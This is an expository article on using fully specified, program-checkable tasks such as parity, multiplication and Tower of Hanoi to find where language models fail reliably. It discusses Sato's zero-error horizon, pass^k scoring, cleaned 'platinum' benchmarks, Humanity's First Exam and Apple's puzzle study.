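# Fully specified tasks as tests of where AI systems fail reliably

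## What a fully specified task is and how one is built

A fully specified task is a problem whose statement contains every rule needed to solve it and whose correct answers a program can compute or check. Examples include finding the parity of a string of bits (whether it has an odd or even number of 1s) and moving a stack of disks between pegs under the rules of the Tower of Hanoi. Translating a poem is not a fully specified task, because competent readers can disagree about the result and no program can settle the disagreement. Researchers use fully specified tasks to test artificial intelligence systems, especially language models, because they can produce as many problems as they like, choose how hard to make them, and know the right answers without asking anyone. They mostly want to find the size, structure or wording at which a system starts to fail, and also whether it fails there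 again. An instance is one concrete problem of a task, such as finding the parity of 11000. A failure is reliable if the system gets an instance, or a kind of instance, wrong on nearly every attempt. An error on an instance that it usually gets right is a slip.

The practice is older than the current models. In 2015 Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook published bAbI, a set of twenty question-answering tasks whose text came from a small simulated world. Characters walked between rooms and picked things up, and the program that moved them also tracked where everything was. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, in which a neural network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. Networks at the time did almost perfectly on test commands that resembled the training commands, but badly on commands that were longer or used a known verb in new combinations.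 CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, borrowed its method from software testing. Testers write templates that generate many short sentences, each aimed at one ability such as handling negation. Some tests change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a person's name. Commercial programs for judging whether a text is positive or negative failed many of these tests.

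### The systems under test

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a short run of digits. How text is split into tokens matters for tasks about symbols, because a model may receive 11000 as one or two tokens rather than as five separate digits.

At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Sampling means drawing one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different attempts. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). As T approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. Always choosing that token is called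 greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gives only one answer per instance, so telling a reliable failure from a slip usually takes repeated sampling.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. Users had to ask earlier models for one, but developers train reasoning models to write it without being asked. Tool use means the model can call another program, such as a calculator or a Python interpreter, and read the result.

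Testers have to decide before they start whether a model may use tools. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) learned this in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* when they tried to make an old task harder. The task asks for the truth value of expressions such as "(not True) or False", and lengthening the expressions did not stop their reference model from scoring highly. They found that it put the whole expression into a line of Python and evaluated it, so the longer expressions did not test step-by-step logic.

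### From rules to a score

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 tasks for training language models. It defines each task as an input template, a problem generator and a verifier, with a whole number that sets the difficulty. A test needs the same parts, plus a fixed prompt and a rule for turning answers into a score. Parity is simple enough to illustrate all of these parts.

The rule is to answer 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. The size is the length of the string, n. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so 32 of length five and a little over a million of length twenty. The generator is the program that produces instances of a chosen size and structure. When n is small, it can list every string. For longer strings, it sets each bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability and records the random seed so that another laboratory can reproduce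 the test.

Zeng and colleagues sensibly propose that problem size should be defined so that whoever can solve the larger problems of a task can thereby solve the smaller ones. In sorting, for example, the designer can turn a list of N numbers into a list of N + 1 by putting a new smallest number in front, and the solution of the longer list then contains the solution of the shorter. Parity also meets the condition, because adding a 0 to the end of any string leaves the answer unchanged.

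A designer can vary more than length. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 generators with their checkers, separates parameters for difficulty, structure and style. For parity, difficulty would be the length of the string, and structure might be how many 1s it has and where they stand. Style would include writing the string with the letters a and b instead of digits. This is an answer-preserving change, meaning a change to wording, symbols or order that leaves the correct answer the same. Stojanovski and colleagues say their style parameters do not affect difficulty. That is true for a program that counts 1s, but whether it is true for a language model is a disputed empirical question.

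The checker decides whether an answer is correct. For parity, it starts with the value 0, reads the string from left to right and flips the value at every 1. On 11000 the value goes to 1, then back to 0 and stays there, so the correct answer is 0. The checker also has to find the model's answer in its output, which could be "0", "even" or a full sentence, before comparing the two. Mistakes in this process can cause correct answers to be counted as failures. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) gives the example of a multiplication whose result is 1204, where a careless comparison marks "1,204" wrong.

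The prompt is the exact text that the model receives. Sato's multiplication prompt consists of the instruction "Answer with only the integer." and the two numbers. The prompt needs to stay fixed because small changes to it affect the results. With this prompt, a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, multiplied every pair of numbers up to 15 correctly, but it was already making errors at 13 when the prompt told it to act as a calculator.

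The last part to specify is the scoring rule. Sato tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, on all bit strings in order of length, with greedy decoding. It was right on every string of up to four bits, then wrongly answered 1 for 11000. If that were the only error among the 32 strings of length five, accuracy at that length would be 97 percent. Sato's own measure, the zero-error horizon, is the largest size up to which a model answers every instance correctly for a fixed prompt. GPT-5.2's horizon on this task is four.

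Accuracy on parity also has to be compared with chance, since guessing gets about half of the strings right. Older test sets often made guessing easier in this way. Kazemi and colleagues found that 8 of the 23 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a popular collection of reasoning problems, had only two possible answers, and that some tasks had shortcuts. In one task that asks which shape a series of drawing commands produces, three line commands always meant a triangle. By contrast, the probability of guessing all 32 five-bit strings correctly is about one in four billion.

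### Computing, testing and replaying

For parity, the checker computes the one correct answer and compares the system's answer with it. The same method works for sorting, multiplication and any other task that has only one right answer and that a conventional program can solve quickly.

Many problems have several right answers or take too long to solve. For these, the checker can test a proposed solution against the rules without having a solution of its own. In Sudoku, it confirms that the given digits are still in place and that every row, column and block contains each digit once. Checking can be much faster than solving. A Hamiltonian path, for example, is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. No known method finds one quickly in every network, but a program can quickly check a proposed route. Zeng and colleagues use the same asymmetry in calculus. Their generator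 picks a function and differentiates it, and the model has to recover the original, so the testing program never has to integrate.

When the answer is a sequence of moves, the checker is a simulator. For the Tower of Hanoi, it tracks the disks on each of the three pegs, applies the model's moves one at a time, and stops if a move lifts a disk that is not on top or puts a larger disk on a smaller one. It then checks whether all disks have reached the target peg. The designer has to state in the rules whether any legal sequence is acceptable or only the shortest, which has 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. The simulator also records where a solution went wrong, which is often more informative than a right-or-wrong score. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BEYONDBENCH*, report that on a 127-move puzzle ordinary language models went wrong around move 23 and reasoning models around move 89,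 although both would have scored zero if marked only right or wrong.

### Solvable instances and unique answers

If an instance has no solution, even the best checker counts every answer as a failure, and the model is blamed for the designer's mistake. This has happened most visibly with some River Crossing puzzles in a 2025 study by researchers at Apple. The opposite mistake is to assume that an instance has one solution when it has two. A checker that holds only one of them will mark the other as wrong. Both faults produce errors that repeat on every attempt, so they look exactly like reliable failures.

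A parity question always has an answer, because every string has either an odd or an even number of 1s. For a puzzle, the designer has to show that a solution exists, and one way is to start from a solution and work backwards. Zeng and colleagues make a Sudoku by filling a complete valid grid and then hiding some of the cells, so at least one solution must exist. This doesn't guarantee that the solution is unique, since hiding enough cells allows other completions, so they check answers against the rules rather than the original grid.

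BeyondBench instead searches for the solutions. After the generator produces an instance, a solver (a program that works systematically through the possible assignments) finds every solution. If there are none, the program discards the instance. If there is one, that is the answer. If there are several, the program lists them all and accepts any of them. The list is necessary for puzzles like N-Queens, where there are 92 ways to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

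Srivastava and colleagues add the condition that the answer must fit within the number of tokens a language model can write. At roughly 12 tokens per move, an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 3,060 tokens and a ten-disk one takes 12,276, not counting any reasoning. Their program estimates the length in advance. If the prompt, solution and a reserve for reasoning would use more than 85 percent of the limit, it cuts the problem size by a fifth and tries again.

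The resulting suite has 44 tasks, from adding up lists to Sudoku and logic grids. Srivastava and colleagues ran 101 models on it, with 1,000 instances per task variation for the open models and 100 per task for the commercial ones. With tools available, GPT-5 scored 97 percent on the easy tasks and 72 percent on the hard ones. Across models, Sudoku accuracy fell from 80–90 percent on four-by-four grids to under 10 percent on nine-by-nine grids. The models are no longer current, so the figures are best read as an illustration of how much accuracy can change with a task's size setting.

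### Leakage

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which includes published test questions. A model may therefore answer a question correctly because it has already seen the answer, a problem called leakage or contamination. A generator partly solves this because the tester can use it to make new instances on the day of the test.

Srivastava and colleagues estimate how well generating new instances protects against leakage. They argue that each of their tasks can produce more than 10¹⁵ instances, so even a training set holding 10¹² of them would have less than a one in a thousand chance of containing a freshly generated one. But they count combinations of settings and random seeds, and different seeds can give the same problem. There are only 288 complete four-by-four Sudoku grids, for example. Parity reaches 10¹⁵ strings at length 50, but a model could well have seen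 every string of length five many times. The argument is therefore sound for large instances but weak for small ones, where surprising failures tend to occur. As evidence that leakage inflates scores on older tests, they also report that models scoring above 90 percent on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, get only about 50 percent on newly generated tasks. But those tasks come from BeyondBench's hard suite, which includes problems such as Sudoku that are harder than school arithmetic, so scores could drop even without leakage.

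New instances of a task are still the same kind of task. Srivastava and colleagues accept this and count learning a general method from similar problems as real learning. But the generators are now also used for training, which changes what a high score means. Reasoning Gym and the tasks of Zeng and colleagues exist largely for training, and *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes a public training collection that includes bracket-matching problems, which test designers have long favoured. Zeng and colleagues kept 50 of their 400 tasks out of training and tested on those, which is a stricter precaution than generating new instances with a different seed.

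### Benchmarks that people label

People wrote or collected the questions for most well-known benchmarks and recorded the answers. They made mistakes, which hardly mattered while models made many more. The mistakes start to matter when models reach 95 percent accuracy. At that point, researchers tend to call the benchmark saturated, attribute the remaining errors to bad labels and move on to something harder.

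Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked whether the remaining errors really were bad labels. They took fifteen older benchmarks, in most cases a random subset of the questions, and gave each question to several leading models. Whenever at least one model disagreed with the recorded answer, a person looked at the question. They corrected wrong labels and removed questions that lacked information, allowed several readings or contradicted themselves, such as a GSM8K problem that begins with ten stalls of cows and ends with twenty. They called the cleaned sets "platinum" benchmarks to mark a step up from the "gold" labels of ordinary ones, as they explained in an earlier workshop paper on ten of the sets, *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*.

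| Benchmark | Questions examined | Removed | Relabelled | Average errors per model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| MMLU High School Math | 270 | 2 | 0 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| SQuAD2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Object Counting | 200 | 9 | 0 | 6.3 | 4.8 |

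On eight of the fourteen text benchmarks, more than half of the apparent model errors came from faults in the benchmark, and the rest were real. OpenAI's o1 at its highest effort setting did best overall but still missed 2 of the 274 remaining GSM8K questions and 5 of the 195 pronoun questions. The models tested were the leading ones in January 2025 and have all been superseded, so the error counts are weak evidence about current systems, though the finding about labels is not outdated in the same way. The cleaning was also incomplete by design, because nobody checked questions where every model matched the recorded answer, and some of those may still be faulty.

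Program-generated questions were more reliable, but some were still bad. Two of the three logic sets, both generated by program, had no bad questions. The third, Object Counting, had nine in 200. A program can add correctly and still produce an unclear question.

After removing the false errors, Vendrow and colleagues also noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had twice finished a division exactly and then rounded the whole number up, turning 737 buses into 738. They wrote a generator for similar problems, in which n × k people need buses with k seats each, so the answer is n. The model made this mistake in 20 percent of cases when n was prime, and less often as n gained more divisors. They also generated questions asking which of two events happened second. Three models named the first event more than 85 percent of the time, while guessing would have been wrong half the time. By the definitions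 above, the bus errors were slips, clustered around certain numbers, and the event errors were a reliable failure. Showing this difference required generated questions, because two wrong answers in a labelled benchmark are too few to establish how often a model fails.

In February 2026 a contributor to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026) described how ChatGPT got an easy problem wrong and then discussed its mistake intelligently. The blogger had read that AI can solve problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and wondered how to reconcile this with the error. One guess was that the competition results came from a different system than the free chatbot, and another was that the model does well only where the answer is on the web. Researchers with better controlled tests disagree just as widely about what such errors mean.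 Some take a single error as a warning about everything built on that step, while others see a limit on reasoning, the ordinary build-up of small errors, or a habit of following familiar wording. A carefully built task can establish that a capable system got an easy, fully stated problem wrong, but it does not settle what we can learn about the system from the error.

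## The view that any error on an easy case matters

Some researchers think a system that gets a short, fully stated problem wrong has a defect, whether or not the mistake reveals anything about how it reasons. Sato imagines an AI that trades on sophisticated financial theories and suffers huge losses because it multiplied 127 by 82 incorrectly, and another that runs a nuclear reactor and opens a door because it misjudged the parity of a status flag, 11000. Either mistake would do just as much damage if it were a meaningless slip.

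In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue from more ordinary uses. If a model solves a problem on most attempts but not all, or solves one problem but fails a close variant, people can't tell which jobs to give it. For automated workflows and urgent tasks, they need high confidence that it won't fail at all. Kelly and colleagues say standard benchmarks hide this weakness because they measure the hardest things a model can do (its "ceiling") rather than the easy things it does every time (its "floor").

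Sato accepts that people rarely need a language model to count the 1s in a five-character string, but points out that small calculations also turn up inside larger problems. A wrong product in a chain of thought, for example, can spoil everything after it. This is a fair point, though it assumes that a model makes the same errors in the middle of its own reasoning as when a tester demands an immediate answer. A model that gets a product wrong when it answers immediately may well get it right when it writes out the long multiplication line by line.

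### The zero-error horizon

Sato's measure, the zero-error horizon, has a short formal definition. Fix a model, a task and a prompt. Let Bₙ be the set of all instances of size n, and let Tₙ be the set of all instances of size n or smaller. Let C be the set of instances that the model answers correctly with greedy decoding. The horizon is

max {n : Tₙ ⊆ C},

the largest n for which C contains every instance up to that size. In multiplication, Sato takes the size of a × b to be the larger of the two numbers. B₃ then contains five pairs (1 × 3, 2 × 3, 3 × 3, 3 × 2 and 3 × 1) and T₃ contains nine. In general Tₙ contains n² pairs.

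An instance just beyond the horizon that the model gets wrong is called a limiter. It proves that the horizon is no larger, and anyone with access to the model can check it. Sato measured GPT-5.2 on four tasks: multiplication, parity, deciding whether every opening parenthesis in a string has a matching closing one, and finding the smallest number of colours needed for the points of a network so that linked points differ. The table gives each horizon, the number of instances it covers, and the limiter. The parentheses are spaced only to make them easier to count.

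| Task | Size | Horizon | Instances covered | Limiter | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | Larger number | 126 | 15,876 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Parity | String length | 4 | 30 | 11000 | 0 | 1 |
| Balanced parentheses | String length | 10 | 2,046 | ( ( ( ( ) ) ) ) ) | No | Yes |
| Graph colouring | Number of points | 4 | 75 | Links 1–2, 1–4, 1–5, 2–3 | 2 | 3 |

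The horizons can't be compared across tasks, because each has its own unit of size. A horizon of 126 in multiplication rests on nearly 16,000 correct answers, and a horizon of 4 in parity on only 30. (The count of 75 networks treats two networks as different if their points are numbered differently.)

The parentheses task shows where the horizon improves on accuracy. The limiter has 11 characters, five opening and six closing parentheses, and no string of odd length can be balanced. Only 64 of the 2,046 strings of up to ten characters are balanced, so a program that always answered "no" would score 97 percent on those strings. It would score 100 percent at length 11, where GPT-5.2 failed. Its horizon would be 1, because it would get the two-character string "()" wrong.

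In January 2026, Sato also tested the parentheses problem on the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering, using its web interface, and it often gave the wrong answer too. This is some evidence that the weakness is not specific to one prompt. But Sato gives no failure rate, so it is unclear whether the model failed reliably. The horizons of OpenAI's newer models could be much longer.

### What happens as models grow

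Sato measured how the horizon changes with model size in Qwen2.5, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The seven models have between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Each model multiplied every pair of numbers from 1 to 99, 9,801 problems in all. Sato measured the horizon with five differently worded prompts. The last column gives the correlation between how often a multiplication appears in C4, a large collection of web text, and whether the model gets it right.

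| Parameters (billions) | Horizon, main prompt | Range over five prompts | Accuracy, 1 to 99 | Correlation with text frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0–10 | 55.0% | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 10–20 | 75.9% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 15 | 9–15 | 79.3% | 0.19 |
| 7 | 22 | 21–22 | 93.2% | 0.11 |
| 14 | 26 | 26–43 | 97.1% | 0.07 |
| 32 | 33 | 33–46 | 98.6% | 0.04 |
| 72 | 42 | 40–45 | 98.6% | 0.04 |

Sato interprets these results as a shift from recalling answers to using a method. The smallest model gives 2 for 1 × 1, as if it were adding. The next one gives 42 for 1 × 21, perhaps because it confuses the problem with 2 × 21. The 32-billion-parameter model first fails on 34 × 29, giving 1006 instead of 986, which looks like a carrying mistake. In 58 percent of the smallest model's errors and 90 percent of the largest model's, the answer was off by a multiple of ten no greater than 100, so the last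 digit was right. Larger models also had relatively more trouble with problems that involve carrying, as one would expect from a system that does long multiplication.

A model that relies on patchy memory should have a short horizon even if its accuracy is high. Suppose a model has memorised 99 percent of all products, and the gaps in its memory are scattered at random. The chance that it knows all 100 products up to 10 × 10 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. For the 400 products up to 20 × 20, the chance is under 2 percent. The 72-billion model got 141 of the 9,801 problems wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, the chance of a horizon of 42 or more would be less than one in a hundred billion, so the errors must be concentrated among the larger numbers.

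That rules out random gaps, but not memorisation. Small products are presumably more common in text than large ones, so a model that had memorised the common ones would also fail mainly on large numbers. The falling correlation in the last column counts against this explanation, but part of the fall is a statistical artefact. If no two products are equally common and a model gets a share p of the problems wrong, the correlation can't exceed √(3p(1 − p)), even if all the errors fall on the rarest products. This ceiling is 0.86 for the smallest model and 0.21 for the largest, because the largest makes so few errors. As a fraction of its ceiling, the correlation drops from 0.31 to 0.18. Larger models seem to depend less on frequency, but the change is much smaller than the sevenfold drop in the raw correlation.

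The variation between prompts is a more practical problem. With the main prompt, the horizon grows as model size increases from 14 to 32 to 72 billion parameters. With the prompt that tells the model it is a calculator, the three horizons are 41, 46 and 40, so the largest model has the shortest horizon. Sato recommends measuring with several prompts and using the lowest result in safety-critical work. Taking the lowest result restores the expected order, with horizons of 26, 33 and 40, but a sixth prompt could lower any of them.

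Sato also argues that the horizon avoids an arbitrary choice. Reporting accuracy requires choosing a range of problems, and that range can make a model look better than it is. Up to 20 × 20, the 7-billion model looks about as good as the 72-billion one, and the difference appears only over a wider range. The horizon needs no such range, but it does need a definition of size, which is also a choice. If the size of a multiplication were the number of digits in its larger number, every model in the table except the smallest would have a horizon of 1, since each gets all single-digit products right and some two-digit product wrong.

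### Testing everything or testing a sample

Measuring a horizon means testing every instance, which takes many runs. The usual alternative is to test a random sample. If a model gets a share p of all instances wrong, its chance of a perfect score on N randomly drawn instances is (1 − p)ᴺ. After a perfect score, a tester who wants 95 percent confidence can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of approximately −ln(0.05)/N, or about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

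With 1,000 random multiplications and no errors, the tester can be fairly confident that the error rate is under 0.3 percent. There are 16,129 pairs of numbers up to 127, so the system could still get as many as 48 of them wrong. If 127 × 82 were the only one it got wrong, a sample of 1,000 different pairs would miss it 94 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single bad pair, the tester would have to test 95 percent of the pairs, so testing all of them would take little extra work.

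Exhaustive testing is clearly better for small instances, but it soon becomes impossible for larger ones because the number of bit strings doubles with each added character. To speed up testing, Sato's program feeds the model a problem together with its correct answer and checks in one pass whether the model would have chosen each token of that answer. It also reuses the computation for text that many problems share, such as the prompt. On a single graphics card, this cut the time to find the horizon of the 3-billion model from 2.7 seconds to a quarter of a second. But for parity, a program ten times faster can only reach strings about three characters longer in the same time. Sato concedes that faster programs won't be enough as models improve and thinks a real solution will need mathematical proof.

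Testers can therefore only sample long strings, and the 3/N bound applies only to the kind of instance they sample. If a generator sets each of 50 bits at random, only about three strings in a million will have fewer than ten 1s. A model could fail on every one of those and still pass a test with thousands of random strings. Testers can partly address this by deliberately varying the structure of the instances and sampling within each kind.

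### The objection that one slip can collapse the measure

A horizon depends on the worst answer, so a single error can lower it sharply. Sato gives the example of a model with a horizon of 100 and a slightly modified version that gets one problem of size 10 wrong. The second model's horizon is 9, although the two are almost identical. Sato replies that the horizon works as an alarm and should therefore be sensitive. Accuracy would barely change between the two versions, so someone who relied on it would never learn of the new error.

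The reply works if the horizon is used as an alarm that prompts someone to investigate, and the limiter shows them exactly where to look. They can check whether the model got the answer wrong or the checker misread it, and they can repeat the question with other wordings to find out whether the failure is reliable. The horizon alone can't show whether a failure is reliable, because it rests on a single greedy answer per instance, and even that answer may depend on tiny details of the computation. When Sato's faster program performed the same operations in a different order, rounding differences changed the results for fewer than 1 percent of instances, although the horizons stayed the same.

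The horizon is much less convincing as a way of ranking models. The 32-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter Qwen models made 140 and 141 errors, yet their horizons are 33 and 42 with the main prompt, and another prompt reverses their order. Reporting accuracy, the horizon and the limiter together would be more useful than reporting any one of them alone.

Sato also wants to use the horizon as a guide to what people can safely entrust to a model. A failure at size 127 shows that the model can fail at that size, but a perfect record up to 126 holds only for one prompt with nothing before it. In practice, multiplications usually come up in the middle of a conversation or document. Sato acknowledges this and calls safety within the horizon a rule of thumb.

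### The case for testing without tools

Sato gives several reasons to test models on multiplication without a calculator, even though a model with one might have an infinite horizon. The main reason is to learn what the model itself can do. The others concern how people use models. A model has to decide when to call a tool, and it may skip the call for a small multiplication and get the answer wrong. In a long task, it may skip the call to save time or space. It can also mishandle a correct result, and Sato cites research in which models became markedly less certain about what to write next just after a tool returned its output. Finally, a system without tools is simpler and easier to maintain.

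These reasons justify testing models without tools, but they don't show that the failures persist in a system that has tools. Experiments on systems with tools would be needed to measure how often a model skips the calculator or misuses its output, and Sato's tests included no such systems. Kelly and colleagues also tested models without tools, for a similar reason. They limited their exam to single questions so that the scores would reflect the model and not the software around it.

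### Two ways to count repeated attempts

Kelly and colleagues take a different route to the same concern. They ask each question several times and use two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k are correct, and they take it from work that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. If a model answers an item correctly with probability q on each independent attempt, then

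pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and pass^k = qᵏ.

The score on a whole test is the average over its items. With k = 1, both measures equal ordinary accuracy. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of items the model ever gets right, and pass^k approaches the share it never gets wrong.

Three imaginary models, all with an accuracy of 97 percent, show what the measures add:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Gap (points) |
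|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets every item right 97% of the time | 97% | Nearly 100% | 88.5% | 11.5 |
| Always gets 97% of items right, never the other 3% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 0 |
| Always gets 94% of items right, the other 6% half the time | 97% | 99.6% | 94.4% | 5.2 |

The first model only makes slips. It can do everything on the test, but more than a tenth of the items will go wrong at least once in four attempts. The second model only fails reliably, so repeating a question doesn't change the result. A user could learn to avoid the items it fails, whereas the first model's errors could occur on any item. Ordinary accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models, but the gap between pass@4 and pass^4 does. The third model is in between, with unstable answers on a small group of items. A model that gets everything wrong also has a gap of zero, so a zero gap doesn't necessarily mean a model performs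 well.

Testers usually draw more than k answers and average over every way of choosing k of them, which makes the estimate less noisy. For example, if five of six answers to an item are correct, five of the 15 possible sets of four answers contain no error, so the item counts as one third towards pass^4.

### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Kelly and colleagues published an exam of 544 questions that they designed to be easy for people. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the questions combine text with an image and 228 are text only. Google keeps 432 of the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

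Only part of the exam consists of fully specified tasks. In eight of its 136 groups of questions, the model must manipulate symbols strictly by rule, and three more groups cover basic arithmetic. A program can't compute the number of mugs in a picture from a stated rule, so a person has to supply the correct answer to questions like that and may get it wrong.

To choose the questions, Kelly and colleagues first collected popular social media posts showing new models making elementary mistakes. They expanded these into 500 trial questions and sorted the skills involved into 23 kinds. Then they wrote new questions, called seeds, each aimed at a single skill. They kept a seed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Reviewers also had to agree that the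 question was easy to explain, that people could answer it without expert knowledge, and that a leading model's failure on it would seem absurd. In all, 321 seeds passed.

Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each seed question in the final exam heads a family of four, and that the other three change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. Some of these changes preserve the answer, while others lead to a new answer by the same steps. The main score, family pass^4, counts a family as passed only if the model answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The models had no web search and could not run code. Faisal reports that they answered each question six times. The published scores are evidently averages over choices of four attempts from those six, since the top score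 of 92.4 percent would be 125.7 of the 136 families, which is not a whole number.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96 and 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and all reached 100 percent on family pass@4, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once. On the stricter family pass^4, they averaged 85.8 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent. Faisal gives 80.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 73.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The weakest model scored 18.6 percent. The gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 points for the best model to 80.1 for the worst.

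These gaps suggest that the leading models' errors come mostly from inconsistency rather than a complete inability to do the tasks. But the errors aren't spread evenly. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent of questions correctly on a single attempt. If each answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, all 16 answers in a family would be right only 70 percent of the time. The actual figure is 92.4 percent, because the errors are concentrated in a small share of families, which average between four and five wrong answers each. Of the imaginary models above, GPT-6.2 Astra most resembles the third, whose answers are unstable on a small group of items.

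The family score doesn't distinguish between two forms of this instability. A model that occasionally slips on each of the four questions fails the family, and so does one that always solves three of them and usually fails the fourth. The second model's fault is more specific to one variant, so it is probably easier to find and correct. Scoring pass^4 separately for each question would help to tell these cases apart.

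Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas finds that the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image in 31 percent of wrong answers, and miscounted objects in 23 percent. Images appear in 58 percent of the questions, which explains some of this imbalance, but wrong answers were still at least about twice as likely on questions with images as on those without. More reasoning before the answer also helped much less with images than with text. For text tasks like parity, the exam is therefore less discouraging than its headline figures. Some of the counting errors may be related to the limited counting capacity that other researchers have measured with sequences of symbols.

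Small differences in the ranking don't mean much. The four questions in a family resemble one another, so the exam is closer to 136 independent tests than to 544. By a rough calculation, that gives GPT-6.2 Astra's score a margin of four or five points either way. The choice of seeds may also have favoured OpenAI. Of the five models used to select them, two were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a question had more chances to be included because a Gemini or Claude model got it wrong. If new models share some of their predecessors' weaknesses, this would lower the scores of Google's and Anthropic's models more than OpenAI's.

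Because of this selection, the scores also don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues discarded every seed that all five models answered correctly on all four attempts, and models presumably answer most easy questions that reliably. In *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, Rojas (2026) concludes from the exam that even the best model gets roughly one in thirteen easy questions wrong when asked repeatedly. But that figure refers to families of four questions, each of which the model had to answer four times, and all of them descend from questions that some model had already gotten wrong. On the other hand, the scores may understate how hard the questions were for the models of the time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress on the exam over the previous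 six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

The comparison with people also needs care. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt. That is lower than the leading models' single-attempt accuracy, even though excluding seeds that two or more raters got wrong favoured people. If human errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. But they probably aren't independent, since someone who has understood a question once will usually get it right again. A fair comparison would require asking people the same questions, with the same variants, four times each.

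## The view that puzzles expose a limit on reasoning, and the reply that the tests were faulty

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They argued, based on errors on simple puzzles, that reasoning models lack a general ability to solve problems, and that the models' accuracy collapses to almost zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. Newspapers covered the paper widely. Critics said the tests were faulty, mainly because some of the puzzles had no solution and some of the solutions were too long to write out. Either problem can arise in any fully specified task. The Apple team later published a revised version with replies.

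### The four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles because they did not trust scores on mathematics tests. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American competition for school students, than on the 2024 edition, although people did better on the 2025 one. The models' training data may have included the 2024 questions, a problem the researchers hoped to avoid with puzzles.

| Puzzle | Size n | Task | Shortest solution |
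|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | Move the stack to another peg without putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Checkers of each colour | Make red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one opposing checker | (n + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Pairs of an actor and an agent | Get everyone across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with other agents unless the actor's own agent is there | Grows roughly in line with n |
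| Blocks World | Blocks | Turn two stacks of blocks into one stack that alternates between them | Grows roughly in line with n |

The researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same network: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The chain of thought of these reasoning models is visible, so the researchers could also check the solutions the models tried along the way. The reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini is hidden, so they checked only its final answers. Each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times, without tools, and could write up to 64,000 tokens. The simulator that checked the moves accepted any legal solution, not just the shortest. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

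### What the Apple team found

The results differed across three ranges of difficulty. On small puzzles, the ordinary models matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a size that depended on the puzzle and the model, both kinds failed on nearly every attempt. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves.

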